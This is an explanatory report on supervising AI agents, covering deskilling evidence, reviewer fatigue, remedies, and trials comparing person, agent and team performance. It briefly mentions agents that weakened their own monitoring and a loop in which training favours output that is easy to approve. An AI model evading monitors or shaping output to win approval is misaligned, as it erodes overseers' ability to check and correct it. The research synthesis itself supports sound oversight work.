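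The time a supervisor needs to catch up affects when an agent should ask. If the supervisor needs 20 minutes to understand the work and 3 to answer, the question takes 23 minutes instead of 3. With 60 minutes at stake, the agent should ask only if its confidence is below about 62%. This is another reason to ask early, when there is little to catch up on.

A busy supervisor may skip the 20 minutes of catching up and answer anyway. Suppose that makes 20% of their answers wrong, while a supervisor who catches up is always right. Skipping then saves time on average only if a wrong answer wastes less than 100 minutes. The agent receives a prompt reply in both cases, so response time is a poor measure of understanding, as it is in driving.

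A level-two user who has done part of the work should have less to catch up on, and regular consultations may have a similar effect at level three. The driving studies can't show how large the benefit is, since even their longest average takeover lasted only 20 seconds. A developer could roughly estimate it by interrupting some jobs after one hour and others after six, then timing how long supervisors take before they can correctly explain what the agent has done.

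## Keeping the supervisor able to supervise

A supervisor who returns to an agent after six hours can catch up by reading its files and logs, if they still know the work well enough to judge what they read. That knowledge usually comes from doing the work, which the agent has taken over. Researchers worried about this long before AI agents existed, but good measurements are recent, and they give different estimates of how much skill people lose and for how long.

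### What automation leaves to people

Bainbridge described the problem for operators of industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who watches the machine and takes over when it fails. A takeover usually means something is wrong, so it requires more skill than normal running. But the machine has been doing the normal running, so an operator who was once experienced is out of practice and "may now be an inexperienced one".

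Practice maintains knowledge as well as manual skill. Bainbridge argued that people learn how a process behaves by using what they know and seeing the results, and that they recall most easily what they use often. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience. Many of the people who now supervise coding agents likewise learned to program before the agents existed.

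Laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. A common remedy was to make operators write down readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely deal with a real fault.

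Her paper is an argument with examples, mostly from process plants and aircraft. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. People did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, which then failed. Slower decisions after the failure were associated with low *situation awareness*, meaning a poor grasp of what was happening in the task. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had while the system worked. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people were passively receiving information instead of working things out.

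A supervisor can often regain lost awareness of a job by reading about it, but regaining a lost skill takes practice.

### A loop that could make approval easier

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies these ideas to agents. Mitchell was also the lead author of the 2025 case against fully autonomous agents. The new paper argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue their own goal while checking the agent's accuracy, approving its actions and anticipating harm, and the agent produces plans and results faster than they can read them. Over time, they get worse at looking for evidence and considering alternatives because they have fewer occasions to do either.

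The paper also describes a "potential" feedback loop. A tired person approves a plan because the explanation reads smoothly. The developer counts the approval as a success and uses it in training. The next model then produces confident summaries and simplified plans that are easier to approve, and people examine them even less. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever developers measure approval but want well-examined work.

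| Link in the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Tired people approve more readily | Measured within a session: Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands after many prompts |
| Developers treat approval as success | Partly documented: they often judge agents by completion rates and user disapproval, but it isn't clear how many approvals enter training |
| Training favours output that is easy to approve | Conjecture for agents: people prefer chatbots that agree with them, but the paper cites no agent that changed because of careless approvals |
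| Easy output weakens scrutiny further | Partly shown: people mistake fluent writing or the presence of citations for accuracy, but the paper cites no measurement of this getting worse from one model to the next |

The paper gives no example of the whole loop, and one recent trend weakens it. Developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models. Mitchell and colleagues mention this as a reason not to count on human feedback to correct models, but it also reduces the influence of tired approvals. Products that leave most approvals to a classifier have fewer human approvals to learn from. The loop is probably a greater risk for work such as report writing, where user ratings may be the main measure of quality, than for code that a developer can test automatically.

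Evidence of fatigue is also not enough to show that overseeing agents does lasting damage, because fatigue may pass after a night's sleep. Most of the available measurements are of people who used AI to do a task, not people who spent months supervising agents.

### Doctors after routine AI use

The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen. They switched it on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had an average of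 nearly 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study can't show that AI caused the drop. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres could see more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload could explain the result. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose real skill in three months.

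The results of the AI-assisted examinations support his caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, which is also below the earlier 28.4%, although such tools have usually raised detection in randomised trials. The drop could be due to chance. If it is real, either something else lowered both rates, or the doctors had become less attentive even with the tool on.

A prospective trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

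| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors showed a statistically significant improvement while using AI. The experienced doctors had no measurable gain, so they may never have relied on the tool enough to lose skill. Their results are also compatible with a drop to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest loss.

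Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing could explain why the two studies' results differ. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Polish result may therefore reflect a temporary habit of relying on the tool. This is only slightly reassuring for people who supervise agents, because they may keep using the agents every day.

Another study, by Okumura's team, followed doctors for three years and found that their detection rates without AI didn't decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal", but doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?*, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or weakly designed studies and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

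### Programmers and other learners

Experiments with programmers have better controls, but most test whether people learn a new skill, not whether they lose an existing one. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 developers to work with an unfamiliar programming library, with or without a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. All of them then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the assistant group didn't finish the task significantly sooner. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell what is wrong with a piece of code, as a supervisor of coding agents must.

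Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant. In three, people left much of the coding or debugging to the assistant, and their average scores ranged from 24% to 39%. In the other three, people asked conceptual questions or made sure they understood the code, and their average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. Each group was small, and because people chose how to work, the more motivated developers may have scored better anyway.

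In *(Im)Paired Programming*, the closest experiment to a comparison of levels, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game. One group used an agent based on GPT-4.1 that edited their code and let them accept or reject each change. The other group used a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students with the agent finished sooner and more accurately, but then did much worse on questions about their own code, even though they had been able to review every edit and read the agent's summaries.

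The gap appeared in three of the four kinds of question. It did not appear in questions about how the game would behave if someone changed part of the code, which are arguably the most useful kind for a supervisor. Students also had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better, but only because they started with more complete code. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse.

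Many students don't remember code that an AI helped them write. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who had AI help with 26 who didn't. Straight afterwards, 48% of the students with AI help could accurately recall a line from their own submission, compared with 85% of those without it.

Short periods of help can affect familiar skills too. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen people GPT-5 for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, these people solved 57% of the remaining problems, compared with 74% for a control group. However, the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems, and people with AI could solve enough of them without knowing how to do fractions. A second experiment,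 with 585 people, instead screened participants with a test beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The effect was small, but it appeared after a session of about 15 minutes. People who mainly asked the AI for answers scored 65%, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints.

AI help can improve or harm people's later performance. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised 211 people's later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, with most of the gain lasting a week. In a trial by Bastani's team, about a thousand school students practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 17% worse in a later exam than students who had practised without AI, while a version that gave hints instead of solutions caused no detectable harm.

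Other evidence is weaker. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, against 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. However, people who were struggling may have been more likely to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a change in how competitive programmers practise that is consistent with AI use, but it didn't show that AI caused the change. Studies of professionals over several years would be more informative, but *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) says long-term evidence of engineers' experience is largely missing, and its own study concentrates on their perceptions. Fan concludes that the evidence can't yet support a claim about the whole population in either direction.

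### Remedies and their costs

Mitchell and colleagues list about two dozen remedies, drawing on earlier research and some ideas of their own. They don't test any of them.

Reviewers can record their own view before they see the agent's proposal, so that the proposal can't influence it. This takes longer. Suppose a reviewer handles 40 decisions a day, and each takes one minute to review, or six if they form a view first. Forming a view first on every decision would raise the daily total from 40 minutes to four hours. Doing so on a random tenth would raise it to only one hour, and would still show how often the reviewer and the agent disagree.

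Software can also add friction before important actions, for example by asking which assumption the approval depends on or by offering several options. The questions have to be few, since ordinary permission prompts are already a form of friction, and testers using them stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Balepur and colleagues found that students who automatically accepted the agent's edits understood their code less well. That is some reason to slow people down, though those students may just have been less interested.

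*Planted errors* show whether a reviewer is paying attention. If a reviewer misses one, the company can give them a break, different work or more training. Anthropic's trial shows that planted errors can measure attention, but it didn't test whether they improve it. At one planted error a week, collecting 20 results from one reviewer would take five months, and a reviewer who caught 12 of the 20 could still have a true catch rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. To avoid this, a company could put the error only in what the reviewer sees and reveal it immediately afterwards.

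*Breaks and rotation* address fatigue. The vigilance research supports limiting how long anyone watches an uneventful process, but rest can only restore the reviewer's normal performance, which was poor in Anthropic's trial even at the start. A colleague who takes over a long task also lacks the previous supervisor's awareness of the situation. Bainbridge noted that plant operators about to take manual control came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. The best time to change supervisors is therefore between tasks, or when there is little to catch up on.

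*Regular unaided work* is the oldest remedy. Bainbridge suggested giving operators manual control for a short period in every shift, or simulator practice if that was impossible. At one plant she knew of, operators switched the process to manual at night when no managers were present. The lost output may be tolerable. If an agent triples someone's output, working without it one day in ten reduces the total by about 7%.

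The Polish colonoscopy study casts some doubt on this advice, because its doctors' unaided detection rate fell even though they were already doing nearly half their examinations without AI. If AI caused the drop, frequent unaided work didn't prevent it; otherwise, the study isn't evidence for or against the remedy. What people do during unaided work probably matters as well as how often they do it. Shen and Tamkin attribute their control group's better scores to running into errors and resolving them independently, but a doctor who misses a growth may never find out about the error.

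An agent could also provide some of the practice. Fan describes a trial with 968 people in which AI gave feedback on their attempts at empathic communication, and their skill improved by 0.98 standard deviations. *Agents That Teach* (2026) proposes designing coding agents so that developers keep learning as they work. General training in how AI goes wrong may not be enough. In one trial in Sánchez's review, doctors with such training still followed a model's mistaken advice.

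The last remedy is to *separate the reviewer from whoever gains by approval*. A developer with a deadline and a manager whose bonus depends on output both have a reason to accept an agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues argue for separation on the basis of such incentives and don't report a trial. Separation is difficult at level two, where the person who understands the work best has done part of it and wants it finished. A second reviewer could check only the consequential actions, but would need time to understand them.

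Companies may also monitor reviewers for inattention. Shorter review times or fewer disagreements with the agent can be signs of it, although reviewers will also disagree less if the agent has improved. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know that software is timing them can leave a page open without reading it. Reporting results only for whole teams would protect individuals but make it harder to identify a reviewer who needs a rest.

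Users may dislike the remedies too. Mitchell and colleagues cite initial evidence that people prefer systems that don't reduce their overreliance. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students preferred the agent because it was quick and easy, although they said they understood their code less well. A company that adopts the remedies may therefore lose customers to one that doesn't, so employers and regulators have more reason than individual users to demand them.

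### Will the problem solve itself?

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. One is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. They also cite users' accounts of losing concentration and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI.

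The reply rightly distinguishes evaluating results from authorising actions, but the rest of it is weaker. Brain connectivity while writing an essay is weak evidence of whether someone can supervise an agent a year later, and the Norwegian trial gives some support to the view that the effects are modest. But people don't always adapt usefully, and many users of coding agents adapted to permission prompts by switching them off.

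Another objection is that better tools, such as clearer explanations and logs, will suffice. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but reply that people need attention and judgement to use an explanation, that explanations can be wrong or create unjustified trust, and that no interface can fix a long shift or an unqualified reviewer. This reply is convincing for tools that give the reviewer more to read, but less so for tools that take decisions away from the reviewer. Anthropic's classifier, for example, stopped dangerous commands far more often than its testers did. Mitchell and colleagues include automatic checks among their remedies, and for routine actions the evidence for these is now better than for any attempt to keep a person alert.

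The final objection is that alignment will make human oversight unnecessary, because models will reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, that laws and safety frameworks still require oversight, and that training on users' preferences can reward agreeable output over sound work. The first point is right for now, and the OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring are evidence for it. But neither an agent's unreliability nor a legal requirement makes a human supervisor reliable. The reply shows that agents need some kind of check, and a company still has to find out whether a person can provide it.

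### Whether levels two and three protect skill

A person who shares the work will probably stay more skilled than one who only approves it, but no published experiment seems to have compared levels two, three and four over time. The students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment either wrote code with limited help, which is close to level one, or told an agent what to change and reviewed the result, which has elements of levels one and four. Neither group shared a plan with the agent or answered its questions.

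Older research makes it plausible that partial autonomy helps supervisors maintain awareness. Endsley and Kiris found that people's level of control affected how much awareness they lost. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved. The evidence on hints suggests that people also learn more when they do some of the thinking.

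At level two, however, people practise only the steps they keep. The researchers who used Cocoa for a week kept close reading and strategic decisions. If they left every search to the agent for a year, they might get worse at noticing what a search had missed. A level-three user practises even less of the work. They use expertise when they tell the agent which data source deserves more trust, but they don't build any unless they later learn whether the answer was right. A level-four user who spends a day a week working without the agent might therefore keep more skill than a level-two user who always does the same easy steps.

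To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to the three levels with the same agent for several months, then measure how well they work unaided and how many of the agent's errors they catch. Until then, a company that chooses level two to preserve skill should have people do the steps they need to understand to supervise the rest. Companies usually give people whatever the agent does badly, which is how Bainbridge's operators ended up with an arbitrary collection of tasks.

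## Testing whether person and agent do better together

Even a skilled and attentive supervisor may add nothing to an agent's work, or make it worse. To find out, a company has to compare the person and agent together with the person alone and the agent alone. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, make this a rule that the team should be kept only if it beats each alternative by a margin chosen in advance. That margin can account for the person's time. Suppose an agent succeeds on 85% of tasks alone and on 90% with a person who spends 20 minutes on each. Each extra success takes 400 minutes of the person's time, so the team is worth keeping only if preventing a failure is worth more than that time.

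Many studies don't test how the agent performs alone. Such studies can show that AI helps people, which researchers call *augmentation*, but not that the team does better than either the person or the agent alone, which they call *synergy*. Evidence of augmentation is enough for a hospital that must have a doctor make the decision, but a company that is free to let the agent work alone needs evidence of synergy.

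### Two meta-analyses

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known summary of this research, found that on average, teams of people and AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. It is now mostly of historical interest, because it covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, few of which used today's kind of AI.

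When people outperformed the AI, the two together usually did better than either alone, but when the AI was stronger, the team usually did worse than the AI alone. One experiment shows both patterns. An AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%, but people who saw the AI's answers reached only 69%. In a bird identification task, the AI again scored 73% and people scored 81%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who know a subject better than the AI also know better when to overrule it.

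The kind of task mattered too. Teams showed a loss when they chose between fixed options, such as "fake" or "genuine", and a gain when they created something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 results came from creative tasks, and the gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update limited to generative AI. In the update, AI agents find the papers and extract the results. Both analyses use Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

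| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 results from 106 experiments | 1,955 results from 420 papers |
| Team compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 (171 results) |

If scores follow a normal distribution, a gap of −0.35 means that a random result from the better of the person and the AI working alone would beat a random team result about 60% of the time. The true gap may be somewhat smaller. The estimate shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. Choosing the better of the two as the baseline after seeing the scores also favours whichever one was lucky. If the person and the AI were equally good and each average came from 50 results, this would inflate the baseline by about 0.08 standard deviations, too little to explain the whole gap.

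Neither analysis provides much evidence about levels two and three. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three of its experiments divided the work between person and AI in advance. The 2026 update found better results, relative to both baselines, when people and AI divided the work. This is encouraging for level two, but the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways.

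The update also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it will be slow to reflect the newest models. It treats speed as another measure of performance and doesn't weigh the person's time against the quality of the result.

### Trials in medicine

Medicine has some of the clearest cases in which adding a person made the result worse. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, and took 46 seconds less per case. Both differences could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

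A later study compared o1-preview, a newer OpenAI model, with GPT-4 and with physicians. The table shows the median scores reported in *"Thinking" AI Outperforms Human Doctors on Real-Life Data*.

| | Physicians alone | Physicians with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone | o1-preview alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| Deciding how to manage a case | 34% | 41% | 42% | 89% |

The diagnosis test had only six cases, so none of its differences is statistically significant. At face value, physicians with GPT-4 scored 16 points lower than GPT-4 alone in diagnosis and about the same in case management. The second row also shows how quickly such results go out of date, since physicians with GPT-4 scored less than half as much as GPT-4's successor.

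Both models are now old. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reported that the company's system diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases correctly, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. If the pattern from the 2024 meta-analysis still holds, a gap this large makes it more likely that giving a physician the final say would lower the score. Only a trial that tests the physician and the system together can show whether this happens.

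Khosravi and Huo reanalysed two studies in which clinicians judged chest X-rays or possible melanomas with and without AI. The data cover 8,723 judgements in six settings. In all six, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone (clearly so in four) but worse than the AI alone. These systems classify images and don't act as agents, so the results apply most directly to agents whose supervisor makes the final choice between fixed options.

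The medical reference service epocrates summarises an article that treats radiology as an exception, where doctors and AI work best together because AI alone hasn't reliably beaten physicians. The chest X-ray results are evidence against this, but they come from a single collection of readings.

An analysis of 52 clinical studies, whose abstract appears in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, also found that human-AI teams rarely reach their full potential. Clinicians benefited more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case before seeing the output. Advising reviewers to record their own view first may therefore not lead to better decisions.

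### Trials in programming

The strongest result in favour of teams comes from *CentaurEval*, a programming benchmark. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) gave 45 computer science students and recent graduates four tasks each, two with GitHub's Copilot and two without AI. Copilot also attempted 450 similar tasks alone. The comparison used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model.

| | Tasks solved | Average time, with a failure counted as 60 minutes |
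|---|---|---|
| Copilot alone | 0.7% | 60 minutes |
| Person alone | 18.9% (17 of 90) | 53 minutes |
| Together | 31.1% (28 of 90) | 47 minutes |

On these figures, people spent about 4.7 hours per solved task working alone and 2.5 hours working with AI. The teams also used more than four times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as Copilot did alone. But extra computing doesn't explain their lead, because Copilot solved only 3.1% of the tasks even with ten attempts at each.

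Luo and colleagues chose the tasks to produce this kind of result. They kept a type of task only if the main model failed at least 95% of the time and several others failed at least 90%. They also added tedious work to slow down people working without AI. The benchmark therefore shows that a person can help an agent with problems it can't solve alone, such as unclear requirements and poorly documented code, but not how common such problems are. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the need for a person depends on the model and that better agents may solve some of the tasks alone.

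Adding AI can also slow people down. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers, working on software they knew well, took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI tools from early 2025. Today's agents are far more capable, so the figure is out of date, but the trial shows that even people who know the work well can lose time by sharing it with AI.

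### Collaborative Gym

Good three-way trials of agents in office work are hard to find. The closest is *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), a test environment that scores what an agent and its user produce together, whereas benchmarks of asking for help score the agent's questions. Its three tasks are planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a research paper, and analysing a table of data.

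In a setup close to level two, the person and the agent share a workspace, such as a text editor, and both can change it at any time. They can also send each other messages without taking turns. The software notifies the agent of changes, so the agent can respond to edits as well as messages.

Shao and colleagues measure how often the person and agent deliver a result within a set number of steps, how good those results are and how satisfied the user is. They also measure how evenly the two take the initiative, with a score of 0 if only one gives direction and 1 if both do so equally often.

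The first tests used a simulated user, a language model that had extra information about what the user wanted. The table compares an agent that worked alone with the better of two collaborating designs, both running on GPT-4o. The last two columns show the delivery rate multiplied by the quality score, so an undelivered result counts as zero.

| Task | Delivered: alone | Delivered: together | Quality: alone | Quality: together | Overall: alone | Overall: together |
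|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip | 87% | 74% | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Related work | 96% | 97% | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Data analysis | 99% | 89% | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Shao and colleagues emphasise that the results delivered through collaboration were of better quality. After accounting for failures, however, collaboration clearly helped only on the related-work task. On data analysis, this collaborative design did slightly worse than the solitary agent with all four models tested. Many failures happened because the agent ignored the user's messages or repeated its own actions.

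Real users did much better. Ninety-nine people completed 150 sessions with the GPT-4o agent, and every session produced a result. Users preferred the joint result to one from an agent working alone in 86% of the trip sessions, 74% of the data analysis sessions and 66% of the related work sessions. Satisfaction was lowest in the related work sessions, at 3.06 out of 5, because users had firm views about how to organise the papers and often had to give step-by-step instructions.

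These preferences are good evidence that users can improve an agent's work when it starts with an incomplete request. But the agent working alone received only that first request, while the collaborative agent could learn more from the user throughout the session. A fairer test would also give the agent working alone a detailed brief that the user spent as long writing as the session lasted. People may also favour a result they helped to make. The main comparison doesn't include people working alone or subtract the value of the user's time, so it can't show synergy.

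Communication failed in 65% of the sessions, for example because the agent didn't report its progress, and the agent lost track of the situation in 40%. In a separate test, 70% of professional travel planners and data analysts preferred the shared workspace to a version that made them take turns with the agent.

### Centaur evaluations

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* that researchers should test *centaurs*, teams of a person and an AI, much more often. They hope this would encourage developers to build systems that help people instead of replacing them. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) makes a similar case and presents the practical difficulties as solvable.

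A centaur evaluation has to specify the people, the interface and the scoring. For example, the organisers might recruit accountants, give them 30 minutes and a spreadsheet with an agent built in, and score the accuracy of the finished accounts. They can also publish transcripts so that others can learn from the best teams.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* describes the result as a function:

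**Y = f(K, L)**

Y is the team's performance, K is the number of tokens or amount of computing the AI may use, and L is the minutes of human time. Setting L to zero gives the AI's performance alone, and setting K to zero gives the person's. Varying L shows how much each extra minute of human time adds.

Suppose an agent scores 70 points alone, 80 with ten minutes of human help and 84 with thirty. The first ten minutes add a point per minute, but the next twenty add only a fifth of a point per minute. A stronger model might score 85 alone and 86 with ten minutes of help. A leaderboard with only team scores would show the best score rising from 84 to 86, but not that ten minutes of help now adds one point instead of ten.

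Such tests could plausibly change what companies build, because developers work to improve benchmark scores, but this is uncertain because developers also have strong commercial reasons to automate. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab is still preparing its own evaluations. Studies with people cost more and are harder to repeat than automatic tests. Simulated users save money, but the results may reflect how the simulation behaves rather than how people do.

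A company can make a similar comparison with its own work, but it normally sees only the team's results. To learn how the person or the agent would have done alone, it has to give some of the tasks again to the agent alone or to a person who hasn't seen the agent's answer. Khosravi and Huo propose a way to choose which tasks to repeat. In a small pilot, the team, the person and the agent all do the same tasks. A statistical model then predicts the missing results for later tasks, and a random selection of repeats corrects its predictions. The method repeats a task more often if its result is hard to predict or the comparison is close, and less often if the repeat is expensive.

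In simulations where one comparison was much closer than the other, this method confirmed that the team was better in 77% of runs, compared with 65% for a standard method with the same budget. When the two comparisons were equally close, it did worse than the standard method, at 39% compared with 44%. A company without a statistician could repeat a random sample of tasks. For tasks such as sending emails or making payments, the repeats would have to run on a copy of the system so that nobody receives the same message or payment twice.

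### Assisted evaluation and its flaw

Feng and colleagues' proposed test of autonomy, which they call an *assisted evaluation*, adds user involvement round by round. Suppose the pass mark is 80%:

1. The agent attempts the tasks with no help and completes 55%. It isn't level five.
2. The user approves or rejects actions and keeps a record of this help. The agent completes 62%, so it isn't level four.
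3. The user also answers questions and gives direction. The agent completes 83% and passes.
4. The evaluator compares the record with the descriptions of the levels and rates the agent level three.

To save time, the evaluator can start at the level they expect and then try more or less help.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, but this procedure rates an agent by the help it needs to succeed. Their description shifts from the involvement "requested by an agent" to the minimum involvement "needed" to pass. These can differ, since an agent may need help it never requests or request help it doesn't need.

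| How the agent works | Alone | With approvals | With consultation | Test rating | Level by design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about every important choice, but continues if nobody answers | 86% | – | – | Five | Three |
| Stops only for passwords and payments, but reads any advice the user sends | 55% | 62% | 83% | Three | Four |

The second mistake is more dangerous. Feng and colleagues suggest that a level-three autonomy certificate could support an argument that an agent is safe because it consults its user. A regulator who trusted the test would expect the second agent to be safe for that reason. In use, the agent would stop for passwords and payments but never ask for advice, and it would fail at 38% of its tasks unless the user offered advice unasked. The test therefore underestimates the autonomy of weak agents, which are the least safe to leave alone.

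The rating also depends on the pass mark. With the same scores, a pass mark of 60% would make the second agent level four, and 50% would make it level five. If the test had 100 tasks, a score of 83% would be compatible with a true success rate from about 74% to 89%, so the agent might not meet the 80% mark. If the same user helps with the same tasks in every round, some of the improvement may come from the user's practice.

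The scores can still guide how much help an agent should get. In the example, the agent scores 21 points higher with consultation than with approvals. If consultation takes ten more minutes of the user's time per task, each extra success takes about 48 minutes. A company can compare that time with the damage from a failure.

To measure autonomy itself, an evaluator should make a person available and record which decisions the agent brings to that person, whether it waits for an answer, what it does without permission, and whether the person can take over. Switching to a stronger model should not by itself change the result, unless the new model behaves differently, for instance by asking fewer questions. The evaluator can then report success rates separately for each amount of help.

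### A checklist for claimed gains

Anyone reading a claim that people and AI do better together can check six things.

1. **The baseline.** In *Human-Guided Agentic AI for Multimodal Clinical Prediction* (2026), human guidance raised an agent's score on one task from 0.49 to 0.73. But the unguided version used only two pieces of information about each case, and the guided one had four rounds of improvement. A fair baseline would let the agent make four rounds of improvements alone. *GUIDE* (2026), a study of updating medical guidelines, found that results got much worse without human experts. The researchers had removed an AI reviewer at the same time, so they can't tell how much the experts contributed.

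2. **The users' skill.** The 52 clinical studies found that junior clinicians gained more from AI than senior ones. A gain among beginners may therefore disappear among experts. If the company plans to have experts supervise the agent, it needs a trial with experts, who should also do the tasks alone.

3. **Real or simulated people.** Simulated users can make a team look better or worse than it is. They may answer every question perfectly, but in Collaborative Gym the simulated trip planners delivered a plan in only 74% of cases, whereas real people always did. A simulation is most useful for finding faults before a trial with people.

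4. **Time spent.** The total should include reading, waiting and correcting, for the person alone as well as the team. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only three studies that they could combine to measure time. On average, clinicians with AI took 0.4 minutes longer, but the true effect could be anything from about four minutes saved to five minutes lost.

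5. **Errors missed.** An average score can rise while serious errors get through. Wang and colleagues found that AI improved the quality of medical documents, but that factual error rates remained at about 26–36%. A good report counts the agent's errors that the person missed and the correct answers that the person changed to wrong ones. The first number shows where the person needs help with checking, and the second shows where they should intervene less.

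6. **The age of the model.** A new model can change the agent's score alone much more than it changes the team's. The company should therefore repeat at least the test of the agent alone after every major upgrade. If the agent now matches the old team score, the company needs a new trial of the team before it can say whether the person still helps.

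## Changing the level after release

A trial of people working with an agent measures how they used it during the trial. After release, people switch off approval prompts, hand over longer jobs and run several agents at once, often without anyone deciding that the agent should have more autonomy. The best measurements of this change come from the companies that sell the agents.

### How users change with experience

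Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies build Claude into their own products. Anthropic could follow whole Claude Code sessions and link them to an account. On the API it could see only single tool calls, such as one search or one file edit, and it analysed about a million of them. To protect privacy, a Claude model labelled the records instead of a person, judging for example how complex a task was and whether anyone was supervising it.

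More experienced Claude Code users approved fewer actions individually but interrupted the agent more often.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

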